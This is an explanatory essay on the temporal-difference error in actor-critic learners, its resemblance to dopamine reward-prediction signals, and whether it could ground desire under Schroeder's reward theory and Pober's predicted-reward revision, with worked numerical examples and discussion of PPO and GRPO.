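# Temporal-difference error in actor-critic agents compared with dopamine reward signals: is it enough for desire?

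## The temporal-difference error in an actor-critic agent

The reward theory of desire holds that an animal desires something for its own sake when its brain treats that thing as a reward. Defenders of the theory locate this treatment in the dopamine system. Actor-critic agents, a family of artificial learners, compute a temporal-difference error that closely resembles the dopamine signal. But the reward used to compute this error comes from outside the agent, typically from a rule that a programmer wrote, so it is unclear whether the error could ground desires in an artificial agent as the theory says dopamine does in an animal.

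Actor-critic agents belong to reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner can improve its behaviour from its consequences. The learner receives a score and learns by trial which behaviour raises it. In much of machine learning, by contrast, the learner compares its output with a known correct answer and reduces the difference. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, an account of the actor-critic design by one of its inventors, calls the score evaluative feedback and adds that it "need not involve pleasure or pain".

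### States, rewards and values

At each step, a reinforcement learner is in some state s, which is the information it has about its situation, such as a board position or the angle and speed of a falling pole. It performs an action a, lands in a next state s′ and receives a reward r. The reward is only a number, and it can be zero or negative. The reward function is the rule that assigns this number to situations or actions. A reward is primary when it does not depend on earlier learning, like food for a hungry animal or the points a game's code awards to a program that plays the game. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas describes reward in machine learning as the researcher's means of communicating what the agent should achieve.

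The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the long run, and that can mean passing up reward now. To compare streams of reward that arrive at different times, most methods add them up with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward on the next step counts in full, a reward two steps away counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward three steps away counts for 0.81. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* also interprets γ as the probability that the agent survives each step, in which case its expected total reward equals the sum of these discounted rewards.

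The value of a state is the average of that sum over everything that might follow, given the agent's policy. A winning position, for example, is worth little to a player who will play badly from there. The agent receives rewards directly but has to learn values, and V(s) is its learned prediction of the value of state s.

An action can have a high value without being rewarding in itself. In an example from Haas, drinking a cup of coffee may be rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans almost certainly is not. Grinding still has a high value because it leads to the coffee.

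An actor-critic agent has two parts. The critic learns and stores value predictions, and the actor holds the policy and chooses actions. The actor could in principle learn from reward alone, but reward is usually absent. A chess program might make forty moves before it receives any feedback, and the final result does not show which moves led to it. This is the temporal credit assignment problem. The critic addresses it by turning rare, late rewards into a useful signal at every step.

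### One error, two updates

That signal is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The last term, V(s), is the critic's prediction before the step. The first two terms estimate the same quantity one step later. They add the reward r that arrived to the critic's prediction for the new state, which is discounted by γ because the rewards it predicts are one step further away. δ is positive when things turned out better than the critic predicted and negative when they turned out worse. Things can turn out better because a reward arrived or because the agent moved into a state from which the critic predicts more reward.

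The formula follows from the definition of value. The discounted sum above can be written as r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …), where the bracket is the same kind of sum starting one step later. Correct values therefore satisfy V(s) = r + γV(s′) on average, and δ measures how far two successive predictions are from satisfying this equation. When the predictions are correct, δ averages zero, but it can still be positive or negative on individual steps because chance can make a step better or worse than average.

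Haas borrows a weather example to show why it makes sense to correct one guess with another. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of rain for Saturday, and on Tuesday the forecast for Saturday drops to 60 per cent. Tuesday's forecast uses an extra day of information, so the forecaster can reasonably move Monday's figure towards it without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday. Barto justifies δ in the same way, because the later estimate includes an observed fact, the reward r, that the earlier one lacked. He compares the procedure to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind", and notes that it converges on the correct predictions under fairly general conditions.

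Setting γ to 0 removes the value of the next state and leaves r − V(s), the reward received minus the reward expected. This is the simplest reward prediction error, and psychologists had a learning rule of this form before computer scientists did, in the model that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. "Reward prediction error" is the general name, and the temporal-difference error is the version that also includes predicted later rewards. The extra term affects what can be learned. Suppose an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then pairs a light with the tone and gives no food. Animals come to respond to the light as well, at least for a while. As *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* explains, the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this, because no reward ever follows the light. The temporal-difference rule can, because its error includes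 the value of the tone, which raises the value of the light as a reward would.

The critic learns by moving its old prediction some way towards the new estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5 the prediction moves half the distance.

The actor learns from the same δ. If the agent has just performed action a in state s, the update changes the actor's adjustable parameters θ so as to raise the logarithm of that action's probability, in proportion to δ:

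θ ← θ + βδ∇log π(a|s)

The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which a small change in θ raises log π(a|s) fastest, and β is the actor's learning rate. When δ is negative, θ moves in the opposite direction and the action becomes less likely. Without the logarithm, common actions would get more updates than equally good rare ones because the agent takes them more often. Taking the logarithm divides each update by the action's probability, which cancels this advantage.

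Suppose an agent can either press a lever or leave it alone, and the probability of pressing is 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 this probability is one half, and the slope of the log-probability of pressing is 0.5. If the agent presses and δ is +1, then with β = 1 the parameter θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of pressing rises to about 0.62. If δ is −1 instead, the probability falls to about 0.38. If δ is 0, θ doesn't change, even if the lever delivered a large reward, because the critic had already predicted it.

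Barto splits δ into two pieces, which helps to explain why one number can train both the actor and the critic. The reward r is primary reinforcement. The rest, γV(s′) − V(s), is what psychologists call secondary reinforcement, the strengthening effect that something acquires because it has come before reward. An actor that repeats whatever had a high δ on the last step learns to collect reward over the long run, because δ already includes the critic's estimate of future reward.

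### A tone, a wait and some juice

A numerical example shows how the error moves during learning. An animal or program hears a tone at an unpredictable moment, waits one step, and then gets juice worth 1. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and let all values start at 0. The silence before the tone keeps a value of 0 throughout, which is a simplification. In a real experiment, long, irregular gaps between tones, together with a γ slightly below 1, would keep that value close to 0. The state after the juice also has a value of 0 because the trial is over.

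On the first trial, no prediction changes until the juice arrives. Then δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the critic raises V(wait) to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from tone to wait brings no juice, but it leads from a value of 0 to a value of 0.5, so δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and V(tone) rises to 0.25. The juice now produces an error of only 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the critic had predicted half of it. On the third trial, the tone itself produces an error for the first time, because the agent moves from silence, which has a value of 0, to a state with a value of 0.25.

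| Trial | δ as the tone begins | δ from tone to wait | δ at the juice | V(tone) afterwards | V(wait) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In every row the three errors add up to 1, the size of the juice. Learning moves the error from the juice back to the tone, the earliest event that predicts the juice. The error stays there because nothing predicts the tone. If the experimenter withholds the juice after long training, the step out of the wait gives δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 at the moment the juice should have come.

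The last row also shows that reward, value and error are different quantities. When the well-trained agent gets its juice, the reward is 1, the value of the state it has just left is 1, and the error is 0.

If the juice arrives only when the animal presses a lever while the tone sounds, the second successful press is followed by δ = 0.5 before any juice arrives. The actor therefore immediately strengthens the tendency to press, using only the critic's prediction, which is how the design addresses the credit assignment problem. Barto works through a longer, similar case in which a monkey reaches for food, picks it up and brings it to its mouth. The errors gradually shift from the taste of the food to the earlier movements, and Barto compares this pattern with recordings from dopamine neurons.

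### The pole balancer of 1983

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) introduced the first well-known actor-critic agent in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, where it had to balance a pole hinged to a cart. The cart runs on a short straight track, and at each step the agent pushes it left or right with a fixed force. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, trace the idea of learning from successive predictions to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program.

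The task came from an earlier program, BOXES, by Michie and Chambers. BOXES divided the possible positions and speeds of the cart and pole into regions, called boxes. For each box, it stored one action and a record of how long the pole had stayed up after the cart and pole last entered that box. It could revise these entries only when the pole fell, so it had fewer chances to learn as it got better at keeping the pole up.

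The 1983 agent kept the boxes and added a critic. Its actor was called the "associative search element" and its critic the "adaptive critic element", and each was a single artificial neuron with one adjustable weight per box. *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars* (Politis and Licata, 1983), by two engineers who rebuilt the system for the US Air Force, has the most exact description of the signal between them. It gives the signal as r(t) + γp(t) − p(t − 1), where p is the critic's prediction, which is δ in different notation. The signal adjusted the weights of both elements, and a fading trace of recent activity let it adjust the weights for boxes the system had left a few steps before, as well as for the latest one.

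The reward was −1 when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track, and 0 at every other moment, so the agent was never rewarded for balancing. *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* (Jervis and Fallside, 1992), which moved the design from simulation to a physical pole, describes the balancing as a by-product of avoiding a penalty signal.

The error is often positive even though the agent never receives a reward above zero. After some falls, the critic assigns negative values to the boxes from which the pole tends to fall. Suppose such a box has the value −0.8, and a well-timed push moves the pole into a safer box with the value −0.2. With γ close to 1, δ is about 0 − 0.2 + 0.8 = +0.6, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the push. Each positive error means that a penalty has become less likely or more distant. Anyone who wants to infer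 desires from δ has to decide what this agent would desire. It could be an upright pole or the absence of the penalty, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either answer.

Politis and Licata confirmed that the method works, but they had to change the simulation first. After they corrected a mistake in the original program, the agent could not learn at all, because the simulated pole reached its limit within a single time step. They lengthened the pole from 0.25 metres to 10 metres, which made it fall more slowly. In a typical run after that, the agent failed 27 times, then kept the pole up for more than ten thousand steps on its 28th attempt, at which point the program stopped the run.

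### Where current systems use the error

Some methods that now train large language models still use the temporal-difference error, though as one component among several. The best known is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017. The review *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) counts PPO among the most used algorithms in the field and describes it as an actor-critic method. When PPO trains a language model, each action is one token (a word or a piece of a word), and the state is all the text before it.

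PPO's actor update depends on each action's advantage, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy would collect on average from the same state. The temporal-difference error δ estimates this advantage. If the critic's values are correct, r + γV(s′) averages to the value of taking action a in state s, and subtracting V(s) leaves the advantage. A single δ is a noisy estimate, and with an imperfect critic it is also biased.

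To trade noise against bias, PPO looks more than one step ahead. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, set out the procedure, generalized advantage estimation. A k-step estimate adds up the rewards of the next k steps, adds the critic's prediction for the state reached after them and subtracts V(s). For k = 1 this is δ. For larger k the predictions in between cancel, and the estimate equals δ now plus γ times the next δ, and so on for k terms. PPO blends the estimates for all k, and the blend works out as a sum of present and future errors in which each further step multiplies the weight by γλ:

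A = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage estimate is the present error alone. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out, and the estimate is the total reward that followed minus V(s). In the second trial with the juice, the estimate for the step out of the tone is 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.75 at λ = 0.5, and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at λ = 1.

In the 1983 design, the same error trained both the actor and the critic, but newer systems don't always work this way. Wei and colleagues describe a common variant that uses one λ for the actor and another for the critic. In their experiments, the critic learns from the full reward that followed, while the actor learns from a blend that relies on the critic's predictions to varying degrees. Their critics also receive information that the actor never gets, including the correct answer in the mathematics experiments.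 The 1983 design is therefore closer than these systems to a dopamine signal that broadcasts one error to many brain areas.

Many language models also learn without a critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each as a whole and compares each score with the group's average. Every token in a response then gets the same advantage, and the method uses no temporal-difference error. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1. Critics take up memory and complicate the code, and their value estimates were often unreliable.

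Interest in critics has since returned, and the same paper tests when they are worth using, in more than 1,200 training runs. It compares PPO with GRPO on two simulated control tasks, mathematics problems and long computer tasks in a terminal, varying the number of attempts per update. PPO generally led when batches were small, but in the simplest setting, a pendulum task of five actions, GRPO led from the smallest batch size of four attempts. In the hardest control setting, a running robot over 200 actions, PPO still led at 65,536 attempts per update unless it relied very heavily on the critic. In the terminal tasks, PPO's lead had disappeared by about two thousand attempts. A critic is therefore worth using when attempts are long and resource-intensive, as they increasingly are for language-model agents. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) likewise finds that methods with a critic learn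 more from the same number of samples.

Having a critic does not guarantee an error signal that behaves like the one in the juice example. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports a failure in the critics of language models that it calls value flattening. The critics distinguish one response from another, but they fail to track how the expected reward changes within a response. If the predictions stay flat and the only reward comes at the end, each intermediate δ is close to zero, and nearly the whole error falls on the final token. Such a system uses the same formula as the pole balancer, but its error stays roughly at the moment of reward, as in the first trial with the juice.

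## The view that a learning signal makes something desired

Whether a quantity like δ could ground a desire depends on what a desire is. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder set out the reward theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward. A person who wants tea tends to make some and to enjoy it, and learns from getting it, so that whatever led to the tea becomes a little more likely next time. Most philosophers have identified desire with motivation, and some with pleasure. Schroeder identified it with reward and treated motivation and pleasure as its usual effects. Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) bases an account of moral motivation on the same theory.

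On this view, to desire P for its own sake is to constitute P as a reward. P is a state of affairs, such as one's drinking some tea. The word "constitute" is used because nothing is a reward independently of the creature that gets it. A bone is a reward to a dog but not to a horse. In the technical sense used here, P is a reward to a creature if the creature's representing P contributes to a learning signal that strengthens whatever the creature was just doing, perceiving or thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) describes this more briefly as using representations of P to drive reward-based learning.

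*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) retells an example from Arpaly and Schroeder. Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches, and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile (or whatever it signifies to him) was a reward, and he becomes more likely to step back at that moment in future. Juan plausibly has an intrinsic desire for his partner's approval. The smile is one form that approval can take, and he probably doesn't desire the smile for its own sake.

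The learning need not show up in behaviour. *Can Machines Have Desires?* (Tan, 2019), a Brown University undergraduate thesis that applies the theory to an actor-critic agent, cites an experiment in which rats heard a tone and then received electrical stimulation of the midbrain areas that release dopamine. Afterwards their auditory cortex processed tones of that frequency better. The cortex did not change when the experimenters blocked its dopamine receptors.

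Schroeder's theory identifies a desire with a lasting feature of how a creature is organised. A creature that wants new skates is organised so that a representation of the skates, if one occurs, will contribute to a reward signal. This allows for the fact that people keep their desires while they sleep, and that someone can want new skates for months while thinking of them only now and then. Philosophers call a desire of this kind standing, and call a desire occurrent while it is affecting thought, feeling or action. A burst of dopamine is over in a fraction of a second, so it could at best be an occurrent desire. Pober compares the lasting arrangement to a light bulb wired to a switch. The representation flips the switch and the light is the learning signal, but the bulb is still there when the light is off.

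So δ could not be a desire, in an agent or in an animal. At most it is the signal that makes some arrangement count as a desire. This is also why the word "contribute" matters. In the juice example, fully predicted juice produces no error, but that doesn't mean the animal has stopped wanting it. The juice still contributes to δ, but the critic's prediction cancels its contribution.

### Radioman and the Weather Watchers

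Schroeder wanted to displace the view that to desire P is to be disposed to bring P about or, more precisely, disposed to do whatever one believes will bring P about. In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call this view the main dogma about desire.

Warren Quinn's Radioman, from 1993, is the best-known case against the motivational view, which holds that a disposition to act is sufficient for desire. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. It is hard to believe that he desires the radios to be on, so the disposition does not seem to be sufficient. There are also more ordinary cases. For example, a tennis player may, out of nerves, serve in exactly the way she believes will produce a double fault. Some defenders of the motivational view answer that a desire must have the function of producing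 action, and that the tennis player's belief does not have this function.

Radioman lacks something that desire requires, but the case doesn't show what it is. Arpaly and Schroeder think it is the learning signal. Quinn thought that Radioman lacks a desire because he sees nothing good in what he does, and Lauria and Deonna list later philosophers who share that reading. In a footnote, Pober mentions a modified Radioman who differs only in that his reward system produces the right signal when a radio comes on. According to the reward theory, this man does desire radios to be on. If he seems to desire this no more than the original Radioman did, the learning signal wasn't what was missing. An actor-critic agent is very like the modified Radioman, since it has a disposition to act, a learning signal and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings about the outcome. Anyone who relies on intuition about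 the first Radioman needs to explain why intuition shouldn't also count for the second.

The argument that motivation is not even necessary for desire uses Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that have never been able to move but have rich feelings about the weather. They feel hope when the sun shines and despair when it is cloudy, so it seems natural to say that they want the sun to come out. Tan argues that they lack even a dormant disposition to act, because a disposition requires an ability. Otherwise, humans might be disposed to photosynthesise. Everyday cases include wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does.

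The usual response is that these are wishes. Behme, in a 2005 review of *Three Faces of Desire*, notes that most of Schroeder's counterexamples work only if "desire" also covers wishes. Tan answers that a person who learns that something can be done after all moves from wishing to desiring, although only their beliefs about the options have changed and not their attitude. That is plausible for the committee, but less so for someone who would like pi to be a rational number.

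Even if the Weather Watchers have desires, they give the reward theory little support. Strawson invented them to defend a pleasure-based theory, and his story describes their feelings but doesn't mention learning. If they never learn anything, so that each sunny day delights them but has no lasting effect on them, the reward theory implies that they desire nothing. Yet everything that made them seem to desire sunshine is still in the story.

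Tan argues against the pleasure-based theory by citing a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues of people with a history of heroin addiction. Participants had to press a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get another dose of morphine. They did so for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. The result separates desire from pleasure. But the evidence that participants constituted the dose as a reward is their effort, and effort is motivation, which Tan has already set aside as inessential. As Tan describes it, the study did not measure a learning signal.

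### One cause for many effects

The thought experiments do not settle the question, and Schroeder's main argument is empirical. Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind, as chemists treat water. People first identified water as the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain. Chemists then found that H₂O explains those properties, and the usual conclusion is that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition would not be water. Schroeder likewise starts from the actions, feelings and habits of attention that people associate with desire and asks what in the brain causes them. If one system causes them all, desire is a state of that system, even if the state can occur without some of its usual effects.

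The candidate is the midbrain's dopamine-releasing reward system, which sends signals to the dorsal striatum, a region that selects actions. When Parkinson's disease destroys most of the system's cells, patients can lose the ability to move voluntarily, and Tan points out that they do not regain this ability by reflecting on what would be best to do. Many pleasant drugs act on the system, and stimulating it directly can cause pleasure. The experiment with rats and tones suggests that the system also changes perception.

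Carolyn Morillo made a similar argument in 1990 but concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure, because she took dopamine release to be pleasure. The evidence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours Schroeder's view. Some pleasant drugs work independently of the reward system, and rats deprived of it still appear to enjoy sweet tastes. If dopamine is one of several causes of pleasure, learning is the better candidate for what the reward system itself does.

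A common cause need not be where desires are located. A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that if every desire has to pass through the dopamine system to reach the muscles, damage to that system, as in Parkinson's disease, will abolish action wherever the desires are. The Parkinson's evidence therefore fits both the view that desires are in the dopamine system and the view that they are elsewhere. The reviewer suspects that some desires come from judgements about what is best, and that this would explain why self-control is available only for certain desires. Most researchers assign self-control to the prefrontal cortex. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that nobody exercises self-control without wanting to. The reviewer replies that the person may no longer want to by the time self-control is needed.

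The argument implies that a creature could have desires without being able to move or feel anything, provided it could represent and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this is hard to accept and that learning-based theories have the least initial credibility of those it considers. Latham and Brook were among the critics in a 2006 symposium on Schroeder's book in the journal Dialogue. The defence is that people don't learn the word "desire" by studying learning signals, just as they don't learn the word "water" by studying chemistry. Holistic theories avoid the problem by requiring only enough of the typical features of desire, none of which is essential. On such a theory, an actor-critic agent would be a marginal case, because it acts and learns but doesn't enjoy anything or judge anything to be good.

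A program that computes δ resembles the dopamine system much as the imaginary liquid resembles water, so perhaps it only looks like the real thing. Pober replies that scientists define the reward system by what it computes from its inputs, not by its chemistry. Arpaly and Schroeder also define a natural kind loosely, as any kind that scientists find useful for explaining, predicting and controlling psychological phenomena at the relevant level. On that reading the material doesn't matter, but it still has to be shown that the agent computes the same thing for the same sort of purpose.

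### Tan's argument for desires in a machine

Tan tries to show this for the pole balancer. The learning signal is easy to identify, since it is δ. Representation is harder to establish, because a number in a program might mean something only to the programmer.

Tan relies on Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), which derives the content of an internal state from what the state does in a system. Shea starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. An outcome is robust if it comes about from many starting points and despite disturbances. For instance, a person reaching for a target will still touch it if it moves during the reach. The requirement of stabilisation excludes outcomes that come about by luck. A ball bouncing at random around a box will eventually leave through a hole in the side, but nothing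 has shaped its path to that end. Natural selection and learning from feedback can both stabilise outcomes.

Internal states acquire content when the system achieves such an outcome by exploiting correlations between those states and conditions in the world. A component's being in state F carries information about a condition G if it changes the probability of G:

P(G | F) ≠ P(G)

Shea adds that this must hold for a single reason, and that the correlation must itself explain how the system succeeds.

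Tan goes through the requirements in order. The outcome is robust because a trained agent keeps the pole up whether it tips left or right. An agent that always pushed right would keep it up only if a hinge stopped the pole from falling left. Feedback stabilised the outcome, because δ strengthened the pushes that turned out better than predicted. Tan identifies the exploited correlation as the one between δ and the difference between received and expected reward, since δ improves the agent's choices only because it tracks that difference.

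Tan's last step is to show that the agent treats r as a reward. In Tan's formula, δ = r − V, r has a plus sign, so it pushes the agent towards whatever produced it, as rewards do. If a programmer reversed the subtraction and changed nothing else, the agent would come to prefer actions that yield less reward than predicted. Tan concludes that if the reward theory is correct, such agents can plausibly be said to have desires.

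### What the agent represents

Tan picks the wrong correlation for showing that the agent represents the pole. Given that δ equals some number, the probability that received minus expected reward equals that number is 1, because the program calculates δ by that subtraction. The same would be true of any two numbers, whatever they stood for. Shea has argued separately that error signals have content, but a representation of the pole has to come from somewhere else. In the 1983 agent, the active box correlates with the pole's angle and speed, and the critic's value for that box correlates with how soon the pole will fall. The agent succeeds by using both correlations. It therefore seems to meet Shea's conditions for representing the pole, though not through the correlation Tan picks.

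On Shea's account, feedback gives behaviour a function only once training has stabilised that behaviour. An untrained agent therefore has a learning signal but no content for a desire, even though the signal changes the agent most at this stage. Shea also allows deliberate design to supply a function. That would give the untrained agent's states content, but the content would depend on the programmer's purposes.

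Tan also misdescribes the reward. In the thesis, r is feedback on the last push and depends on whether the pole ended up more or less upright. The original agent received only a penalty for failing. The standard software version, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, offers that scheme as an option. By default it gives +1 for every step, and a pole leaning 11 degrees gets the same reward as a vertical one, since an episode ends only when the lean exceeds 12 degrees.

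This affects the formula r − V, which leaves out the value of the next state. An agent could learn from r − V if it received a reward for uprightness after every push, but with the original reward it would learn almost nothing. In nearly every box the next step brings a reward of 0, so V settles at 0 and so does the error. The error differs from 0 only at the final step before a fall, when it may be too late for either push to save the pole.

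The full formula solves the learning problem but raises a difficulty for Tan's last step. A well-timed push into a safer box produces a positive δ even though r is 0, because the next state's value contributes to the learning signal just as r does. If contributing to that signal were enough to make something desired for its own sake, the agent would desire every safer box in this way, and the animal in the juice example would desire the tone in this way too.

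Schroeder has a condition that excludes these cases. As Leonard Katz reports in reviewing *Three Faces of Desire* (2005) for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an intrinsic desire must be able to keep producing reward signals without continued association with anything else. The juice example passes this test. If the experimenter stops the juice after long training, the tone still produces an error of 1 at first.

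| Trial without juice | δ as the tone begins | δ from tone to wait | δ when the juice is due | V(tone) afterwards | V(wait) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The tone's value keeps moving towards 0. If the juice then returns, it adds 1 to the error, as it did on the first day. The juice affects the error directly, whereas the tone did so only because juice had followed it. The full formula therefore contains something close to the distinction between desiring a thing for itself and desiring it as a means. Tan's version lacks this distinction because it has no next state, so correcting it helps the reward theorist on this point.

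The reward scheme also affects which desire the agent could have. Arpaly and Schroeder attribute aversions to a punishment system parallel to the reward system. Since the 1983 agent's only rewards are 0 and −1, it could at most have an aversion to failing. The default software agent, which earns +1 per step, would desire to keep going.

Yet these two agents can behave identically. If the pole falls on step T, the total discounted reward is −γ^(T−1) under the original rule and (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) under the default one. The second total is 1/(1 − γ) plus γ/(1 − γ) times the first, so both rules rank all policies in the same order. With γ = 0.95, a box with value v for the first agent has value 20 + 19v for the second. If the two critics start out related in this way, every error in the second agent is 19 times the matching error in the first. For example, a push that moves the first agent from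 a box with value −0.8 to one with value −0.2 gives an error of 0.61, and the same push gives the second agent an error of 11.59. If the second actor's learning rate is divided by 19, the two agents learn identically. On a motivational theory, they want the same thing. On the reward theory, one has an aversion and the other a desire, only because the programmer set the zero point of the reward differently. In an animal, aversion and desire might differ because they involve separate systems or different kinds of feeling, but the agent has only a single number that can be positive or negative.

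The most serious gap is between r and P. Tan concludes that the agent constitutes r, a number, as a reward. The theory requires the agent to represent a state of affairs, P, and requires that representation to drive the learning signal. In Schroeder's picture of the brain, representations of things like food do this by sending signals to dopamine cells. In the pole balancer, code outside the agent checks whether the pole has passed its limit and sends the agent the result as r. The agent's own representations of the pole also feed into δ, but only through V, so they affect it only by predicting reward, as the tone does.

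On Schroeder's view, r itself cannot be the representation, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. As Pober explains, received reward cannot be wrong on this view, because it determines how much reward there is. If a faulty wire delivered −1 while the pole stood upright, the agent would have received −1 and would not have misjudged its reward. Shea's conditions might allow r to be the representation, since r correlates perfectly with failure and the agent learns by exploiting that correlation.

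The agent would come closer to meeting the definition if the design were changed slightly so that the program calculated r from the agent's own estimate of the pole's angle. A representation that can be mistaken would then drive the learning signal directly, and there would be a recognisable P, namely that the pole has fallen. Tan's conclusion fits that agent better than it fits the agent in the thesis.

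### Earned rewards, hunger and addiction

Other objections concern the theory's treatment of human desire. Schroeder argues that learning theory shows what reward is, and that rewarding people means giving them something they desire, so learning theory shows what desire is. Katz thinks this argument depends on using "reward" in two senses. For a psychologist, a reward is whatever strengthens the behaviour that came before it. In ordinary speech, it is something a person has earned or worked for, and it changes behaviour by leading the person to expect more of the same. Schroeder maintains that common sense already recognises the psychologist's kind, which works automatically. He may be right, since parents who buy sweets to end a tantrum often know that they are encouraging more tantrums. But Tan's closing example, a child's trip to Disneyland after the school exams, is a reward in the ordinary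 sense, while the r in a program is a reward only in the psychologist's sense.

Hunger is also awkward for Schroeder's theory, which is odd because the theory began with food as a typical object of desire. Schroeder restricts intrinsic desires to stable, standing ones, but the desire for food comes and goes with appetite. He therefore classes it as instrumental, serving an unconscious desire to keep blood sugar, salt and the like at their proper levels. Katz finds it a stretch to say that these levels are all a hungry child wants for its own sake when it reaches for a roll.

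Addiction raises a moral difficulty. Addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal artificially, so the desire for them can keep growing long after satisfaction stops keeping pace. An addict who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine would then seem to be acting on an enormous desire for the drug. Yet most people judge the addict a little less harshly than a parent who did the same to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that the behaviour makes the desire look stronger than it is. They attribute some of the behaviour to habit and some to a reward system that predicts far more reward from the drug than it delivers, which produces cravings out of proportion to what the addict desires. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is unconvinced, because unlike addiction, habits such as tics are fairly easy to overcome once a person notices them.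 The reviewer adds that cravings may just be what a very strong desire feels like while it goes unsatisfied.

The reply about cravings also commits Arpaly and Schroeder to linking desire to the reward a creature receives and treating the reward it expects as a separate source of motivation. But people reach for things before any reward has arrived. Katz objects that the theory neglects occurrent desires, the ones at work when someone acts. Pober accepts most of the theory but, because of this timing problem, places desire in predicted reward instead.

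## The view that desire lies in predicted reward

In an actor-critic agent, what makes something an object of desire might be the reward r that arrives, the value V that the critic predicts, or the error δ. According to the original reward theory, it is r, or whatever corresponds to r in an animal, because a thing counts as desired if it contributes to the learning signal when the creature gets it. Pober chooses V instead. The error on its own is a poor candidate, even though it is the quantity that dopamine signals resemble.

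The animal still wants fully predicted juice even though δ is 0, which counts against the view that δ measures desire. If juice follows the tone only half the time, the values of the tone and the wait stay near 0.5 (with γ = 1), and each delivery produces an error of about +0.5. If δ measured desire, the animal would want this unreliable juice and be indifferent to juice that always comes. When the animal expects a full portion and gets half, the error is −0.5, even though it still gets juice.

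The reward theorist again replies that the inputs to δ matter, not its total. One more unit of r always adds one unit to δ, so juice contributes as much on the thousandth day as on the first. On this view, desire lies in whatever supplies r, one step before δ.

The same sum subtracts the critic's present prediction, V(s), so that prediction is not an obvious candidate for desire either. Pober's proposal relies instead on the term γV(s′), through which a cue such as the tone raises δ before any reward has come.

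### Marge and Homer

Pober starts from two cases. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them on later occasions. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

If good food is worth 1, Marge's reward system predicted 0 and received 1, so δ was +1. Homer's predicted 1 and received 0, so δ was −1. The original theory bases desire on the reward received, which implies that Marge had desired frog legs all along and that Homer had not desired a Milky Way since childhood. Most people would say that Marge acquired her desire at the party and that Homer had his until the first bite.

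Pober offers Arpaly and Schroeder a possible reply. Perhaps Marge always desired food that tastes like chicken and did not know that frog legs do, and perhaps Homer desired a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Such hidden desires are not absurd, since people do misjudge what they want. Pober still objects that the desires Marge and Homer have on this theory are not the ones anybody would ordinarily ascribe to them.

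The reply about Homer has some independent support. The philosopher Peter Railton holds that a desire contains expectations about its object, and that these regulate the desire over time. Someone who wants to try an exotic fruit, expecting a new and pleasant taste, will want it less if the taste disappoints. The blog post *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009) objects that this person seems to want the fruit only as a means to the taste. Homer's desire may also be instrumental, and neither version of the reward theory is meant to explain instrumental desires.

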